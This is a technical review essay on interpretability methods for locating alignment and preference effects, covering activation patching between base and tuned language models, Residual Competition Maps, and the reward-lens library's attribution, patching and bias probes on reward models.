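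Other researchers treat this as a check on their code. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, swapped the full residual stream between base and tuned checkpoints at the bottom and top of the network. In 15 of 16 cases, the result came within 0.05 of the expected parent model on a scale of discrimination, and the largest discrepancy was 0.12. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how learned prefixes change a model's answers, leaves out the final block because patching the answer token there comes close to reading out the other run's logits.

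The small effect in the late layers is therefore strange. If the swaps did replace the whole stream, the two models must have had nearly the same average margin on these pairs. Tuning would then have made no average improvement for the experiment to localise, and the gain in the middle layers would have appeared only in the hybrids, which scored higher than either original model. Chaudhury does not report the two unpatched margins, which would show whether this is what happened.

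Perhaps the swaps replaced hidden states only at the prompt's tokens and not at the response's. A late swap could then barely affect the response, because few attention layers would remain to carry the new information forward. That would produce a peak in the middle and a decline at the end. The decline would mark the depth by which information from the prompt has already reached the response's tokens, and would be little evidence of where preferences are stored. This is only a guess, since the paper describes replacing a layer's hidden states and mentions no such restriction.

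### One swap out of four

Chaudhury takes the weak effect of the reverse swaps as a sign that alignment information flows in one direction, from the tuned model's middle layers into the base model's output. There are more ordinary explanations. Cutting both models at the same layer gives four possible combinations of lower and upper layers, and two quite different sets of (invented) margins produce the same asymmetry:

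| Lower layers | Upper layers | Either half is enough | Only the hybrid scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned | Base | 5 | 5 |
| Base | Tuned | 5 | 0 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 5 | 0 |

In both cases, putting tuned lower layers into the base model raises the margin by 5, and putting base lower layers into the tuned model changes nothing. When either half is enough, tuning has improved the margin and its changes are redundant, as in an OR circuit. In the last column, tuning has improved nothing, and the high score is an accident of mixing the models. A swap at the last layer should give +5 if the changes are redundant and 0 if the high score is an accident. The reported results for late layers fit the second explanation.

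Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, split five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, at about 60% of their depth and measured all four combinations of lower and upper layers. The score was the logit of the tuned model's preferred token minus that of the base model's, at the first token where the two models disagreed. Replacing the base model's upper layers with tuned ones raised this score by 0.76 when the lower layers came from the base model, and by 2.44 when they came from the tuned model. The tuned upper layers thus relied heavily on the tuned lower layers.

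Write $Y(a, b)$ for the score with lower layers from model $a$ and upper layers from model $b$, with $B$ for base and $T$ for tuned. Zhou's interaction is

$$C = \big[Y(T,T) - Y(T,B)\big] - \big[Y(B,T) - Y(B,B)\big]$$

which is 2.44 − 0.76 = 1.68 on average. If $F$ is the effect of a swap into the base model and $R$ the effect of the reverse swap, a little algebra gives $R = -(F + C)$. A large $F$ with an $R$ near zero therefore requires an interaction about as large as $F$ and negative. Zhou's interaction was positive in all five pairs. The scores and models differ, so this doesn't refute Chaudhury's result, but it does make the asymmetry look unusual.

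The interaction also varies a lot with the kind of training. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned for mathematics, the upper layers raised the score on mathematical prompts by almost the same amount on the base model's lower layers (3.43) as on OpenMath2's own (3.28). In the instruction-tuned versions of the same base model, the upper layers mostly depended on their own lower layers. A single swap cannot distinguish these situations, so Zhou recommends reporting the effect of tuned upper layers on both kinds of lower layers, which takes one more forward pass.

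Laubrock shows that a hybrid can score outside the range of its two parent models. The task was to say whether a German text came from a human or an AI. A score of 0 is chance, and a negative score means that the model ranks the texts the wrong way round. For textbook summaries, the base version of the open model Apertus scored 0.43, and the version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, scored −0.04. A hybrid with the first eight layers from the SFT version and the rest from the base model scored −0.50, while one with only the first layer from the SFT version scored 0.73. Six of the 18 Apertus hybrids scored reliably outside the range of their parents.

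No Apertus hybrid did so on a control task that involved judging factual statements. But the models were good at that task, whereas their scores on the summaries were close to chance, and Laubrock notes that a small disturbance can reorder judgments near chance. The margins of a one-billion-parameter model on human preference pairs could be just as fragile.

Laubrock also divided the swaps by position in the prompt. From layer 14 of 32 onwards, the states of the text being judged carried none of the difference between the checkpoints, while the states at the question and answer cue after it carried much or all of it. Before layer 14, the text's states carried part of the difference in Apertus, but not in the other model, OLMo 2. Swapping all positions together at each layer would not have shown this. The equivalent in Chaudhury's experiment would be to swap the states of the prompt and the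 response separately.

### The sparse regression

Chaudhury's second argument for a single important layer comes from LASSO regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero:

$$\min_w \; \lVert Y - Xw \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Each row of $X$ lists, for one preference pair, the distance between the two models' activations at each of the 16 layers. $Y$ is the change in the margin from patching. Only layer 8 received a nonzero coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as confirmation of a bottleneck there.

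But the coefficient is −0.18. Pairs on which tuning moved layer 8 further tended to have smaller gains, the opposite of what one would expect if movement at layer 8 produced the gains. There may be a harmless explanation. For example, the models may differ most on unusual prompts, where tuning also helps least. The paper does not discuss the sign.

The fifteen zeros are weak evidence too. Each layer's output includes the previous layer's output, so if two models are far apart at layer 7, they will usually be far apart at layers 8 and 9. When several predictors carry nearly the same information, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the others, so it might have kept layer 7 with a different sample of 80 pairs. Resampling the pairs and counting how often LASSO keeps each layer would show how stable the choice is. Even a stable coefficient would not show what changed at that layer, because a distance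 measures only the size of a difference.

### The four-component test

Chaudhury also argues that the effect needs only a few directions in the activations. The test uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in the tuned model's activations. It keeps only the top four and patches the simplified activations into the base model. At layer 9, the average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations.

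According to the text, the four components hold about 15% of the total variance, but the table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. If they hold 98.6%, the simplified activations are almost the same as the originals by that measure, so a similar effect is no surprise. The tuned model's activations would then be low-rank, but this could be equally true of the base model's. If the components hold only 15%, the result is more striking but harder to believe, because the layers above would have to predict a whole response from just four numbers per token (in the decomposition's coordinates).

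The effect size is suspicious as well. If 160 is a change in the log-probability margin, as the description implies, the patch multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about $10^{69}$. No plausible change of preference is that large. It looks more like the patch damaged the model in general and lowered the probability of the rejected responses more. The LASSO coefficient implies that a pair whose layer 8 distance is one standard deviation above average would have a gain 0.18 lower, which is only about a thousandth of the mean.

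The test would improve if it decomposed the difference between tuned and base activations, because that difference is what tuning changed. It would also improve with a control that reduces the base model's own activations to four components and patches them back into the base model. If the control also moves the margin by 160, the effect is not due to alignment.

### Chosen and rejected sources

In another experiment, Chaudhury patched the base model with the tuned model's activations on the chosen response, then with those on the rejected response, then with the difference between the two. Patching in the chosen activations or the difference raised the margin across layers, and patching in the rejected activations lowered it. Chaudhury concludes that the activations encode a directed reward signal.

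The same signs could appear without any such signal. Activations recorded on a response contain information about its words. If the base model receives the chosen response's activations while it scores both responses, they fit the chosen text and disrupt the rejected text, so the margin rises. The rejected response's activations disrupt the chosen text instead, so the margin falls. Alternatively, the base model may have received each set of activations only while scoring the response they came from. In that case, a tuned model that is slightly better at predicting text of any kind would raise the margin when its activations are used to score the chosen response and lower it when they are used to score the rejected one.

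Repeating the experiment with the base model's activations would test the first explanation, because those activations encode the words but are unaffected by tuning. The effect appeared "across layers", which is hard to reconcile with a bottleneck in the middle layers.

### Controls for mixing models

Chaudhury ran two controls in the main patching experiment. Copying the base model's activations into itself changed nothing, as it must if the code works. Replacing a layer with Gaussian noise also left the margin nearly unchanged, which is surprising because losing a whole layer to noise should badly damage the model's predictions. Perhaps the damage to the two responses cancelled on average. In any case, noise is a poor substitute for a tuned model's activations, which have structure that later layers can use. A third test mixed the two models' activations in varying proportions and found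 that the margin rose smoothly as the tuned model's share increased, but most gradual changes to a network, including harmful ones, would also have a smooth effect.

A more informative control would copy activations from a model that had received further training of an unrelated kind. Zhou trained Llama 3.1 8B further on code and on biomedical text, and the interaction between lower and upper layers on general prompts was close to zero in both cases (−0.002 and 0.018). Extra training alone therefore did not produce the interaction that instruction tuning did.

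*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses an even stricter baseline. The researchers test whether training after SFT gave a model a separate internal variable for the carry digit in addition problems. They first copy activations between checkpoints on the same problem and treat any change as disruption from mixing models. They then copy activations from a problem with the opposite carry and count only the additional change. Chaudhury instead counts the whole effect of a same-text transfer, which is a reasonable starting point for learning what tuning changed but cannot separate that change from disruption caused by the transfer. With the stricter baseline, the patches favoured the predicted digit in only 42.2% of cases and never produced the complete predicted answer. The researchers conclude that the tests do not support a simple, easily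 isolated carry variable.

Good controls can also strengthen a claim about location. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how misleading cues in a prompt affect a model's answers before and after post-training. The researchers swapped only the attention patterns of selected layers, which carry much less information than the full residual stream. In Tulu, a tuned version of Llama, swapping one layer and a middle band of layers transferred 88–89% of the difference between checkpoints. Each of twenty random sets of six layers from elsewhere in the network transferred less than 30%. Answers to questions without cues stayed correct, so the swaps had not simply broken the model. One weakness is that the researchers had chosen the single layer using the same test items.

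### Which stage of tuning?

Even a sound localisation would not show which part of the training was responsible. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, but labels the main figure as a transfer from DPO to base. Both descriptions are partly right. According to Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card, the model went through several rounds of post-training, each with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating many answers and keeping the best) and DPO, so the swaps measure the combined effect of all this training.

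So the experiment does not isolate the effect of learning from preferences. The tuned model also learned to follow instructions and to write in the style of an assistant, and either could raise the margin on Anthropic's pairs. The qualities preferred in Meta's data may also differ from those preferred in these 80 pairs. If they do, the average difference between the two models could well be near zero, as the late layers suggest.

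Researchers can separate the effects of tuning stages when a developer releases the checkpoints in between. For Laubrock's textbook summaries, OLMo 2 went from −0.12 in the base model to −0.50 after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed near that level, at −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 in the final model. Someone who compared only the first and last versions might have attributed the change to preference training, when it happened during supervised fine-tuning. In Tulu, by contrast, Zhou's interaction rose from 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning to 1.73 after DPO.

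### Residual Competition Maps

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, also use preferences as a score, but they work on one component of one model at a time. Their method, the Residual Competition Map, records whether each component pushes the model towards a preferred behaviour or away from it. For component $i$ and input $x$, the effect of changing the component from state $a$ to state $b$ is

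$$\Delta_i^{a \to b}(x) = C(M_i^b; x) - C(M_i^a; x)$$

where $C$ is a preference score and $M_i^a$ is the model with component $i$ in state $a$. In the main version, $a$ is an output of zero and $b$ is the component's normal output. A positive value means that the component supports the preferred behaviour, and a negative value means that it works against it. A second version replaces the component's output with an average taken from examples of the preferred behaviour. This measures what the new state does, which may differ from what the component normally contributes.

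The researchers applied the maps to three tasks. In ConFiQA, each factual question comes with a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, and the preferred answer follows the passage. For IMDb film reviews, the preferred continuation is positive. For TL;DR, the preferred text is the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The main models are Llama-3-8B for ConFiQA, GPT-2-large for IMDb and GPT-J-6B for TL;DR.

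Each task has its own score. For ConFiQA, the margin for each answer token is its logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, and these margins are averaged over the answer. The score is the preferred answer's average margin minus the other answer's. TL;DR uses the difference in average log-probability per token. For IMDb, the model writes a continuation and a sentiment classifier rates it, so there is no fixed pair.

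Zhang and colleagues then counted the inputs on which at least one component had a positive effect above a threshold and at least one other had a negative effect beyond it:

| Task | Components tested | Threshold | Inputs with opposing components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 32 attention layers | 0.5 | 283 of 300 |
| IMDb | 160 attention heads | 0.01 | 28 of 300 |
| TL;DR | 128 attention heads | 0.02 | 289 of 300 |

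The rows use different units, so they cannot be used to rank the tasks by how much conflict they involve. For IMDb, the count falls to 3 of 300 when the threshold is 0.1.

A model can give the correct answer even when its components have large opposing effects on that answer's score. In one ConFiQA example, the question is who owns Arsenal F.C., and the passage supports "Kering". The model answers "Kering", although its attention block in layer 1 lowers the score for that answer by 6.8, while the one in layer 30 raises it by 1.8.

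It is less clear how much these counts mean. An input qualifies if two components pass the threshold in opposite directions, which becomes more likely as the number of components grows. If each of 128 heads had an independent 5% chance of passing on the positive side, at least one would pass on more than 99% of inputs. The procedure also selects heads from layers that an earlier scan chose for their strong effects. ConFiQA is better evidence because its scan covers every attention layer.

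Zeroing an entire early attention block may also give later layers off-distribution inputs, a weakness that Mueller and colleagues describe for ablation in general. The 6.8 for layer 1 may partly reflect damage that happened to weaken the rival answer more. Other components can also compensate for a missing one, which would hide its normal contribution.

The maps have some practical value for choosing where to intervene. The researchers trained small interventions on selected heads to make the model follow the passage in ConFiQA. In Llama-3-8B, the preferred answer appeared 79% of the time with heads chosen from the zeroing map, compared with 62–66% for three random selections. An older selection method reached 86%, but heads chosen from the zeroing map did better than that method on both TL;DR models. However, a good place to intervene need not be where the model normally forms the preference.

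### What changed after DPO

Zhang and colleagues made the same map for ConFiQA before and after DPO. The average absolute change in a layer's effect on an input was 1.00 units (95% interval 0.97 to 1.04). In 8 of the 32 layers, the average effect switched between supporting and opposing. Eleven layers still had negative average effects after DPO, and for eight of these the confidence interval was entirely below zero. The researchers conclude that DPO substantially reorganises the effects of components and can weaken opposition without removing it.

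The evidence for reorganisation is decent, but the sign changes are less dramatic than they sound. Before DPO, the confidence intervals of ten layers included zero. A small shift could have changed the sign of those layers' averages, and these layers could account for all eight sign changes. An average near zero can also result from large effects that cancel out. Layer 14 averaged only 0.07 before DPO, but its effect exceeded 0.5 on 40% of inputs and fell below −0.5 on another 29%.

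The claim that DPO weakens opposition has less support. Four layers had intervals wholly below zero before DPO and eight did after it, so by that count reliable opposition became more common. Results on TL;DR, the other task with a before-and-after comparison, also suggest that opposition increased. In GPT-J, the number of inputs with opposing heads rose from 289 to 299 of 300. In LION-Llama-3-8B, all 300 inputs had opposing heads both before and after DPO, but the number of heads with sizeable effects in both directions (each on at least 10% of inputs) rose from 120 to 189 of 256.

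These increases may not reflect more conflict either. DPO trains a model to widen its preference margins. If every effect grows with those margins, more effects will pass a fixed threshold even if the balance between supporting and opposing components stays the same. Dividing each effect by the spread of the model's own scores would help distinguish a change in scale from a change in the components' roles. Mapping the same model after an equal amount of training on shuffled preference labels would show how much of the reorganisation comes from the preferences.

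## Preferred and rejected responses swapped inside reward models

A reward model's score is easier to analyze than a language model's preference margin. The score is computed from a single vector at the last token of a response, while the margin adds up log-probabilities over every token in two responses. The library *reward-lens* uses this to look for the components that favour the preferred response. Its developer, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, treats each preference pair as a ready-made pair of clean and corrupted inputs, with the preferred response as the clean one.

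The library measures a component's importance by attribution, which calculates how much the component adds directly to the final score, and by activation patching between the two responses. The two measures disagree in Nadaf's tests, perhaps partly because of how the library lines up the two responses.

### Splitting the reward into contributions

Let $h$ be the residual stream at the final token after the last layer. The reward head is a vector $w$ of the same length plus a constant $b$:

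$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Like a logit gap, the reward splits into a sum, with terms from the token's embedding $e$ and from the attention outputs $a_\ell$ and MLP outputs $m_\ell$ of all the layers:

$$r = w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell} \big( w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell \big) + b$$

Each term is one component's contribution. Subtracting the rejected response's reward from the preferred one's cancels $b$, and the MLP block in layer $\ell$ contributes

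$$w \cdot \big( m_\ell^{\text{pref}} - m_\ell^{\text{rej}} \big)$$

to the reward differential. Both outputs come from the final token of their own response. A model with 32 layers has 64 such terms, plus one for the embedding, which is zero if the two responses end in the same token.

This leaves out the final normalisation step, which divides $h$ by a number $\sigma$ proportional to the vector's length. (It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which can be folded into $w$.) *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows for language models that the contributions add up only if $\sigma$ stays at its value from that run. The two responses usually have different values of $\sigma$, so each response's terms need to be divided by that response's $\sigma$.

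*reward-lens* leaves out the division by $\sigma$ when it projects onto $w$, which could distort the result. Suppose the preferred response's terms add up to 20 with $\sigma = 4$, and the rejected response's add up to 12 with $\sigma = 2$. The preferred response's sum is 8 higher, but the rewards after division are 5 and 6 (ignoring $b$), so the model scores the rejected response higher. Nadaf also describes a test that checks whether the contributions and $b$ add up to the model's reward. In general, that test cannot pass without the division.

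### Where the preference appears

Nadaf applied the library to two reward models with 32 layers each. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B produces a single score, while ArmoRM-Llama3-8B rates a response on 19 objectives and combines the ratings. For each model, Nadaf used 695 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. There were 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

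To see where a preference forms, the library projects the residual stream onto $w$ after every layer and subtracts the rejected response's value from the preferred one's. It records the first layer at which this gap has the same sign as the final gap and at least half its size. The depths below are fractions of the way through the network, with standard deviations across pairs:

| Pairs | Depth, Skywork | Final gap, Skywork | Depth, ArmoRM | Final gap, ArmoRM |
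|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

The final gaps are averages of absolute values, so they don't show how often a model agreed with the labels. The two models also use different reward scales.

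In Skywork, the gap reaches half its final size about three layers before the end. Earlier layers may already encode which response is better, but in a direction other than $w$. The projection detects only what has been written along $w$, so it would miss this information until the last few layers converted it into a score.

The missing division by $\sigma$ also complicates the halfway mark, because that mark compares the gap at one layer with the gap at another. Nadaf reports that normalising at every layer makes little difference to the depths, but gives no figures.

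The results for ArmoRM are harder to interpret. Nadaf attributes their wide spread to the model's many objectives, but some of it could come from using the wrong direction. The library projects onto the plain average of the 19 objectives' vectors, whereas ArmoRM weights the objectives differently for each prompt. Because the weights depend only on the prompt, they are the same for both responses in a preference pair, so the library could calculate the right direction for each pair instead.

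Attribution also shows large contributions near the end of the network. In both models, the last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each of the three larger categories. In Skywork, the other two leading blocks were nearly always MLPs from the preceding three layers.

### Attribution against patching

By default the library patches by noising, with one block's output at a time taken from the rejected response, and calculates

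$$E = r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{preferred, with the swap})$$

Dividing $E$ by the pair's reward differential gives a normalised effect, where 1 means that the swap removed the whole preference.

Nadaf did this for all 64 blocks, ranked them by the size of their patching effects, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attribution. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

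| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, the first in its category, so this result rests on three pairs, while the results on depth and attribution use the 695 pairs. The p-value of 0.0002 for Skywork's helpfulness result is calculated across the 64 blocks, so it doesn't show whether another pair would give the same result. Patching every block takes about half an hour per pair on one GPU, so 20 pairs in each of the three categories would take about 30 hours per model.

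The *reward-lens* page describes the relationship as "negative to zero, never positive". That is true of the two means, but two of the six correlations are positive. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the Pearson correlation is +0.42, well above the rank correlation of +0.125, so a few extreme blocks strongly influence the result.

The disagreement is clearest for Skywork's helpfulness pair. These are the top three blocks by each measure, in reward units and with layers numbered from 0 to 31:

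| By attribution | Contribution | By patching | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 31 | 5.60 | MLP 0 | 30.31 |
| MLP 30 | 1.90 | MLP 1 | 11.53 |
| MLP 29 | 0.91 | Attention 0 | 6.09 |

The late MLPs that rank highest by attribution have patching effects close to zero. Nadaf explains this by redundancy. Parallel paths can make up for a change in a late MLP's output, but no later block can recover what an early layer failed to provide. On this view, attribution and patching measure different things and need not agree. That may be partly right, but the patching results also depend on what the library copied.

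### Copying by position

According to the *reward-lens* page, preference pairs "give natural controlled comparisons", and Nadaf describes them as providing the clean and corrupted inputs without extra work. The prompt is perfectly controlled because attention moves information only forwards through the text, so the response cannot affect the activations on the prompt. In *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, Wang and Hegde (2024) use this fact to process the prompt once for both responses, which makes training 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast without changing the log-probabilities.

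Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so patching activations at the prompt positions replaces each one with an identical copy. Any effect must come from patching the response, where the pair is not controlled in the same way. Once the two responses differ by one word, every later position also has a different context.

When responses differ in length, the library cuts the source activations to the target's length and copies them position by position. Nadaf calls this copying along the "shared prefix". If that meant only the text the responses have in common, every patching effect would be zero, apart from rounding errors, so the copying must continue until the shorter response ends.

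The library's page includes two pairs as examples. "2+2 equals 4." and "2+2 equals 5." line up perfectly. The other pair has two answers to a request to explain quantum computing. If each word is one token, and the trailing dots are left out, noising does this:

| Position | Preferred response | Copied from the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quantum | Quantum |
| 2 | computing | computing |
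| 3 | uses | is |
| 4 | qubits | when |
| 5 | that | computers |
| 6 | can | are |
| 7 | exist | really |
| 8 | in | fast |
| 9 | superposition | (nothing) |

The first two copies change nothing, because the text up to that point is the same. After that, "qubits" receives an activation computed for "when", and "that" receives one computed for "computers". The words in each pair play different roles in their sentences. The ninth position keeps its own activation, because the rejected response has no ninth word.

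Denoising creates a different mismatch. The rejected response ends at "fast", which receives the activation for "in" from the middle of the preferred response. Denoising never copies the activation for "superposition", from which the model computes the preferred response's reward.

### Why the last MLP may score near zero

The ninth position determines the reward. No attention block follows MLP 31, the MLP in the last layer, so its output at one position cannot reach any other. Swapping MLP 31 at the first eight positions therefore has no effect on the reward. The same is true of any pair whose rejected response is shorter. MLPs 29 and 30 could still affect the final token, but only through the attention blocks that follow them, two for MLP 29 and one for MLP 30.

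If the rejected response is longer, the swap reaches the final token of the preferred response but replaces its activation with one from partway through the rejected response. Attribution instead uses the activation from the end of the rejected response. The two measures compare the same activations only when the responses have equal lengths.

With the ends lined up, the last layer offers a simple check on the code. Only the final division by $\sigma$ comes after MLP 31. If $\sigma$ is held fixed, swapping that block at the final token changes the reward by

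$$\frac{w \cdot \big( m_{31}^{\text{pref}} - m_{31}^{\text{rej}} \big)}{\sigma}$$

which is also its attribution, once that has been divided by the same $\sigma$. A contribution of 5.60 and a patching effect near zero are therefore surprising.

There is good evidence for redundancy. McGrath and colleagues compared the same two kinds of measure, attribution and patching, in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They found that replacing one attention layer's output often made a later attention layer contribute more, while later MLPs that had been opposing the prediction opposed it less. Early layers had large effects when replaced but almost no direct effect on the output. Some mismatch between the two measures is therefore normal, especially in early layers.

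But redundancy requires later components to compensate. McGrath and colleagues, who made their replacements at the final token, found that the two measures agreed better in the late layers, where few components remain to respond. In Nadaf's experiment, by contrast, attribution is large in the late layers but patching there has almost no effect.

Dividing by $\sigma$ can offset a little of the effect of replacing a component's output. The replacement often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' contributions are scaled up. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, estimate that this offsets about 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough indication. The estimate comes from single heads in language models, so an MLP block in a reward model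 could behave differently. If the 30% figure did apply, a contribution of 5.60 would still have an effect of about 3.9.

It seems more likely that the rejected response in this pair was shorter and the swap missed the final token. This is an inference, since Nadaf does not report the response lengths. If it is right, the negative correlation is partly an artefact of the method. Late blocks would rank high on attribution because it uses only the final token, and low on patching because the patch did not include that token.

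### The 30-point effect of the first MLP

Swapping MLP 0, at the other end of the network, changed the reward by 30.31. The average difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses is 6.4 for Skywork's helpfulness pairs, so this one block appears to have an effect almost five times as large.

The right comparison is with this pair's own differential, but neither the published results nor the library's page gives it. The three largest contributions add up to 8.41, but the other 62 terms (including the embedding) could add to that or cancel it. The library stores the differential with every patching result, so the normalised effect could easily have been calculated and reported.

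An unusual pair could have a differential of around 30. If this pair is anywhere near average, though, the swap did more than remove the preference. If the two responses had the same length and the experimenter replaced the embeddings and every block's output with those from the rejected response, the model would give exactly the rejected response's reward, and the effect would equal the differential. With a differential of 6.4, swapping MLP 0 alone would have left the reward about 24 points below that of the rejected response.

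An effect larger than the differential can occur without damage if some blocks favour the preferred response and others oppose it. Removing only a favourable block can then take the score below the rejected response's. But the opposing effects would have to be very large to explain this number, and scrambled input would be a simpler explanation.

Early MLPs help build the representation of each word. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) suggests that the first MLP in GPT-2 small acts as a further embedding step. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how a model assembles a word from several tokens, and measures how close the result is to the word's standard representation. Setting the second layer's MLP output to zero lowered this measure from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP. Doing the same in the first layer had a similar effect, and removing MLPs beyond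 the early layers made little difference.

In the quantum computing example, swapping MLP 0 would leave the fourth position with the embedding of "qubits" and the MLP's output for "when". Later layers would receive mixtures like this at almost every position. A reward model that has learned to penalise incoherent text might give this input a very low score, even if the words in the rejected response were just as good.

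This is also an inference, but it would be easy to test. An experimenter could copy the preferred response's own activations shifted by one token. The source text would then be as good as the target, so a large drop would show that token misalignment alone can produce the effect. The experimenter could also copy activations from a different response with the same length and score. If both controls have small effects, the 30 points are more likely to reflect the preference. The library can also flag patched states that look unlike normal ones.

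Scrambled word representations don't explain all of the large effects. On Skywork's correctness pair, the largest effects came from attention blocks in layers 11, 9 and 14, at 15.75, 13.94 and 13.03, rather than from the first MLP. These are again large compared with the average differential of 4.5. The responses in that pair may share more of their wording, which would make their early activations more alike. One pair from each category is too few to tell whether this is a difference between helpfulness and correctness or just between the two pairs.

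### Lining up responses by meaning

Researchers who compare prompts can partly fix misaligned positions by dividing each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject of the sentence, as Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) do in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can then count as the same position, even though they have different numbers of tokens. A language model can choose and apply the labels.

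The spans have to occur in the same order in every example. That works for prompts with a common structure, but one answer about quantum computing may give a definition and the other an analogy. There may be no counterpart to copy from. (Haklay and colleagues also use the spans to combine scores across prompts, which doesn't require a counterpart for every token.)

Some positions in a pair of responses do correspond. The library could copy from the final token of one response to the final token of the other, since the model computes the reward at both. This would fix the comparison with attribution in the last layer, but not the mismatches earlier in the response. Pairs like "2+2 equals 4." and "2+2 equals 5." avoid these mismatches, but they are rare in ordinary preference data.

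Measuring each position separately would also help. *reward-lens* swaps a block's output at all the overlapping positions at once and gives one number for the block, so a helpful change at one word can hide a harmful change at another. Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem in the name-prediction task with GPT-2 small. When they let positive and negative scores cancel across positions, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by the same method on different samples of the data. Nadaf lists patching by token position as future work.

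### Directions for confidence and hedging

The library also computes mean-difference directions for concepts such as confidence and verbosity, from small sets of contrasting responses. It calculates the cosine between each direction and $w$, then steers with the direction at the final token and measures how fast the reward rises. For Skywork, the results were:

| Concept | Cosine with $w$ | Rise in reward per unit added | Rise divided by cosine |
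|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The reward rose in almost perfectly straight lines, which Nadaf interprets as a strong sign that the model represents these concepts as linear directions. But the library adds the direction at the final layer by default, where only the division by $\sigma$ and the reward head remain. Adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ adds $\alpha\, w \cdot v$ to the projection, whatever $v$ represents. Any direction, including a random one, will therefore produce a straight line as long as $\sigma$ barely changes.

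The last column supports this explanation. If the rise comes only from the projection onto $w$, it should equal the cosine times a constant, and the ratio of the two is nearly the same for all six concepts, so the second measurement adds very little to the first. Adding the direction at a middle layer would be a better test, because later layers would have to process it.

Confidence and hedging are roughly opposites, yet both directions raise the reward, possibly because both sets of examples contain some other difference that Skywork rewards, such as a fuller answer on the positive side. The directions for RewardBench's four categories are also similar in Skywork, with cosines from 0.534 to 0.917. Either a general difference between good and bad responses or a consistent difference in length or in how the responses end would produce this pattern.

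For ArmoRM, the cosines were between −0.052 and 0.080, and Nadaf concludes that no single one of these directions aligns well with the reward. But the cosines are measured against the plain average of the 19 objectives, while the measured rises come from the model's actual output. The ratio between the two varies from 0.05 to 0.10, so the average is probably a poor stand-in for the direction ArmoRM uses.

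### Probes with one to three pairs

Attribution and patching may identify a component without showing which property of the response affects it. The library therefore includes a simpler behavioural test, which scores pairs of responses written to differ in one respect and divides the average difference in reward by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive value means that the model gives higher rewards, on average, to the version with the suspect property.

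| Property added | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to four times the length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confident tone instead of hedging | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| Headers and bullet points | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
| Flattering agreement with a false claim | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |

A fifth probe, for repetition, has only one pair. Its differences have no spread, so the calculation divides by zero and the result is infinite.

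With two pairs, the statistic depends heavily on how similar the two differences are. If flattery lowers the score by 1.0 points in one pair and 1.2 in the other, the statistic is about −7.8. If it lowers the score by 10 points in one and 2 in the other, the statistic is about −1.1, even though the average penalty is more than five times larger. ArmoRM's −11.92 for flattery therefore does not show that it penalises flattery more heavily than Skywork does.

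The flattery probe also changes more than one property. One response corrects a false claim and the other agrees with it, so a model that rewards only accuracy would also penalise the flattering version. In the length probe, the longer response is supposed to have the same content at three or four times the length, which is hard to achieve without padding or repetition. A model could penalise the padding and still score long answers higher in general.

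Nadaf describes the results as directional and recommends at least 30 pairs for each property. Another tool in the library tests for correlations between different kinds of misalignment, using one to three pairs for each kind. Two points always lie on a straight line, so with two pairs nearly every correlation is +1 or −1, and Nadaf does not rely on the exact scores.

In the sample output on the *reward-lens* page, Skywork favours longer, more confident and more heavily formatted responses, the opposite of the measured result in all three cases. The sample may only be meant to illustrate the format. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues systematically tested five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as biases towards the styles of particular language models and certain answer orders. Skywork may be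 an exception on length and confidence, as Nadaf suggests by attributing its results to its training, but five pairs are too few to establish that.

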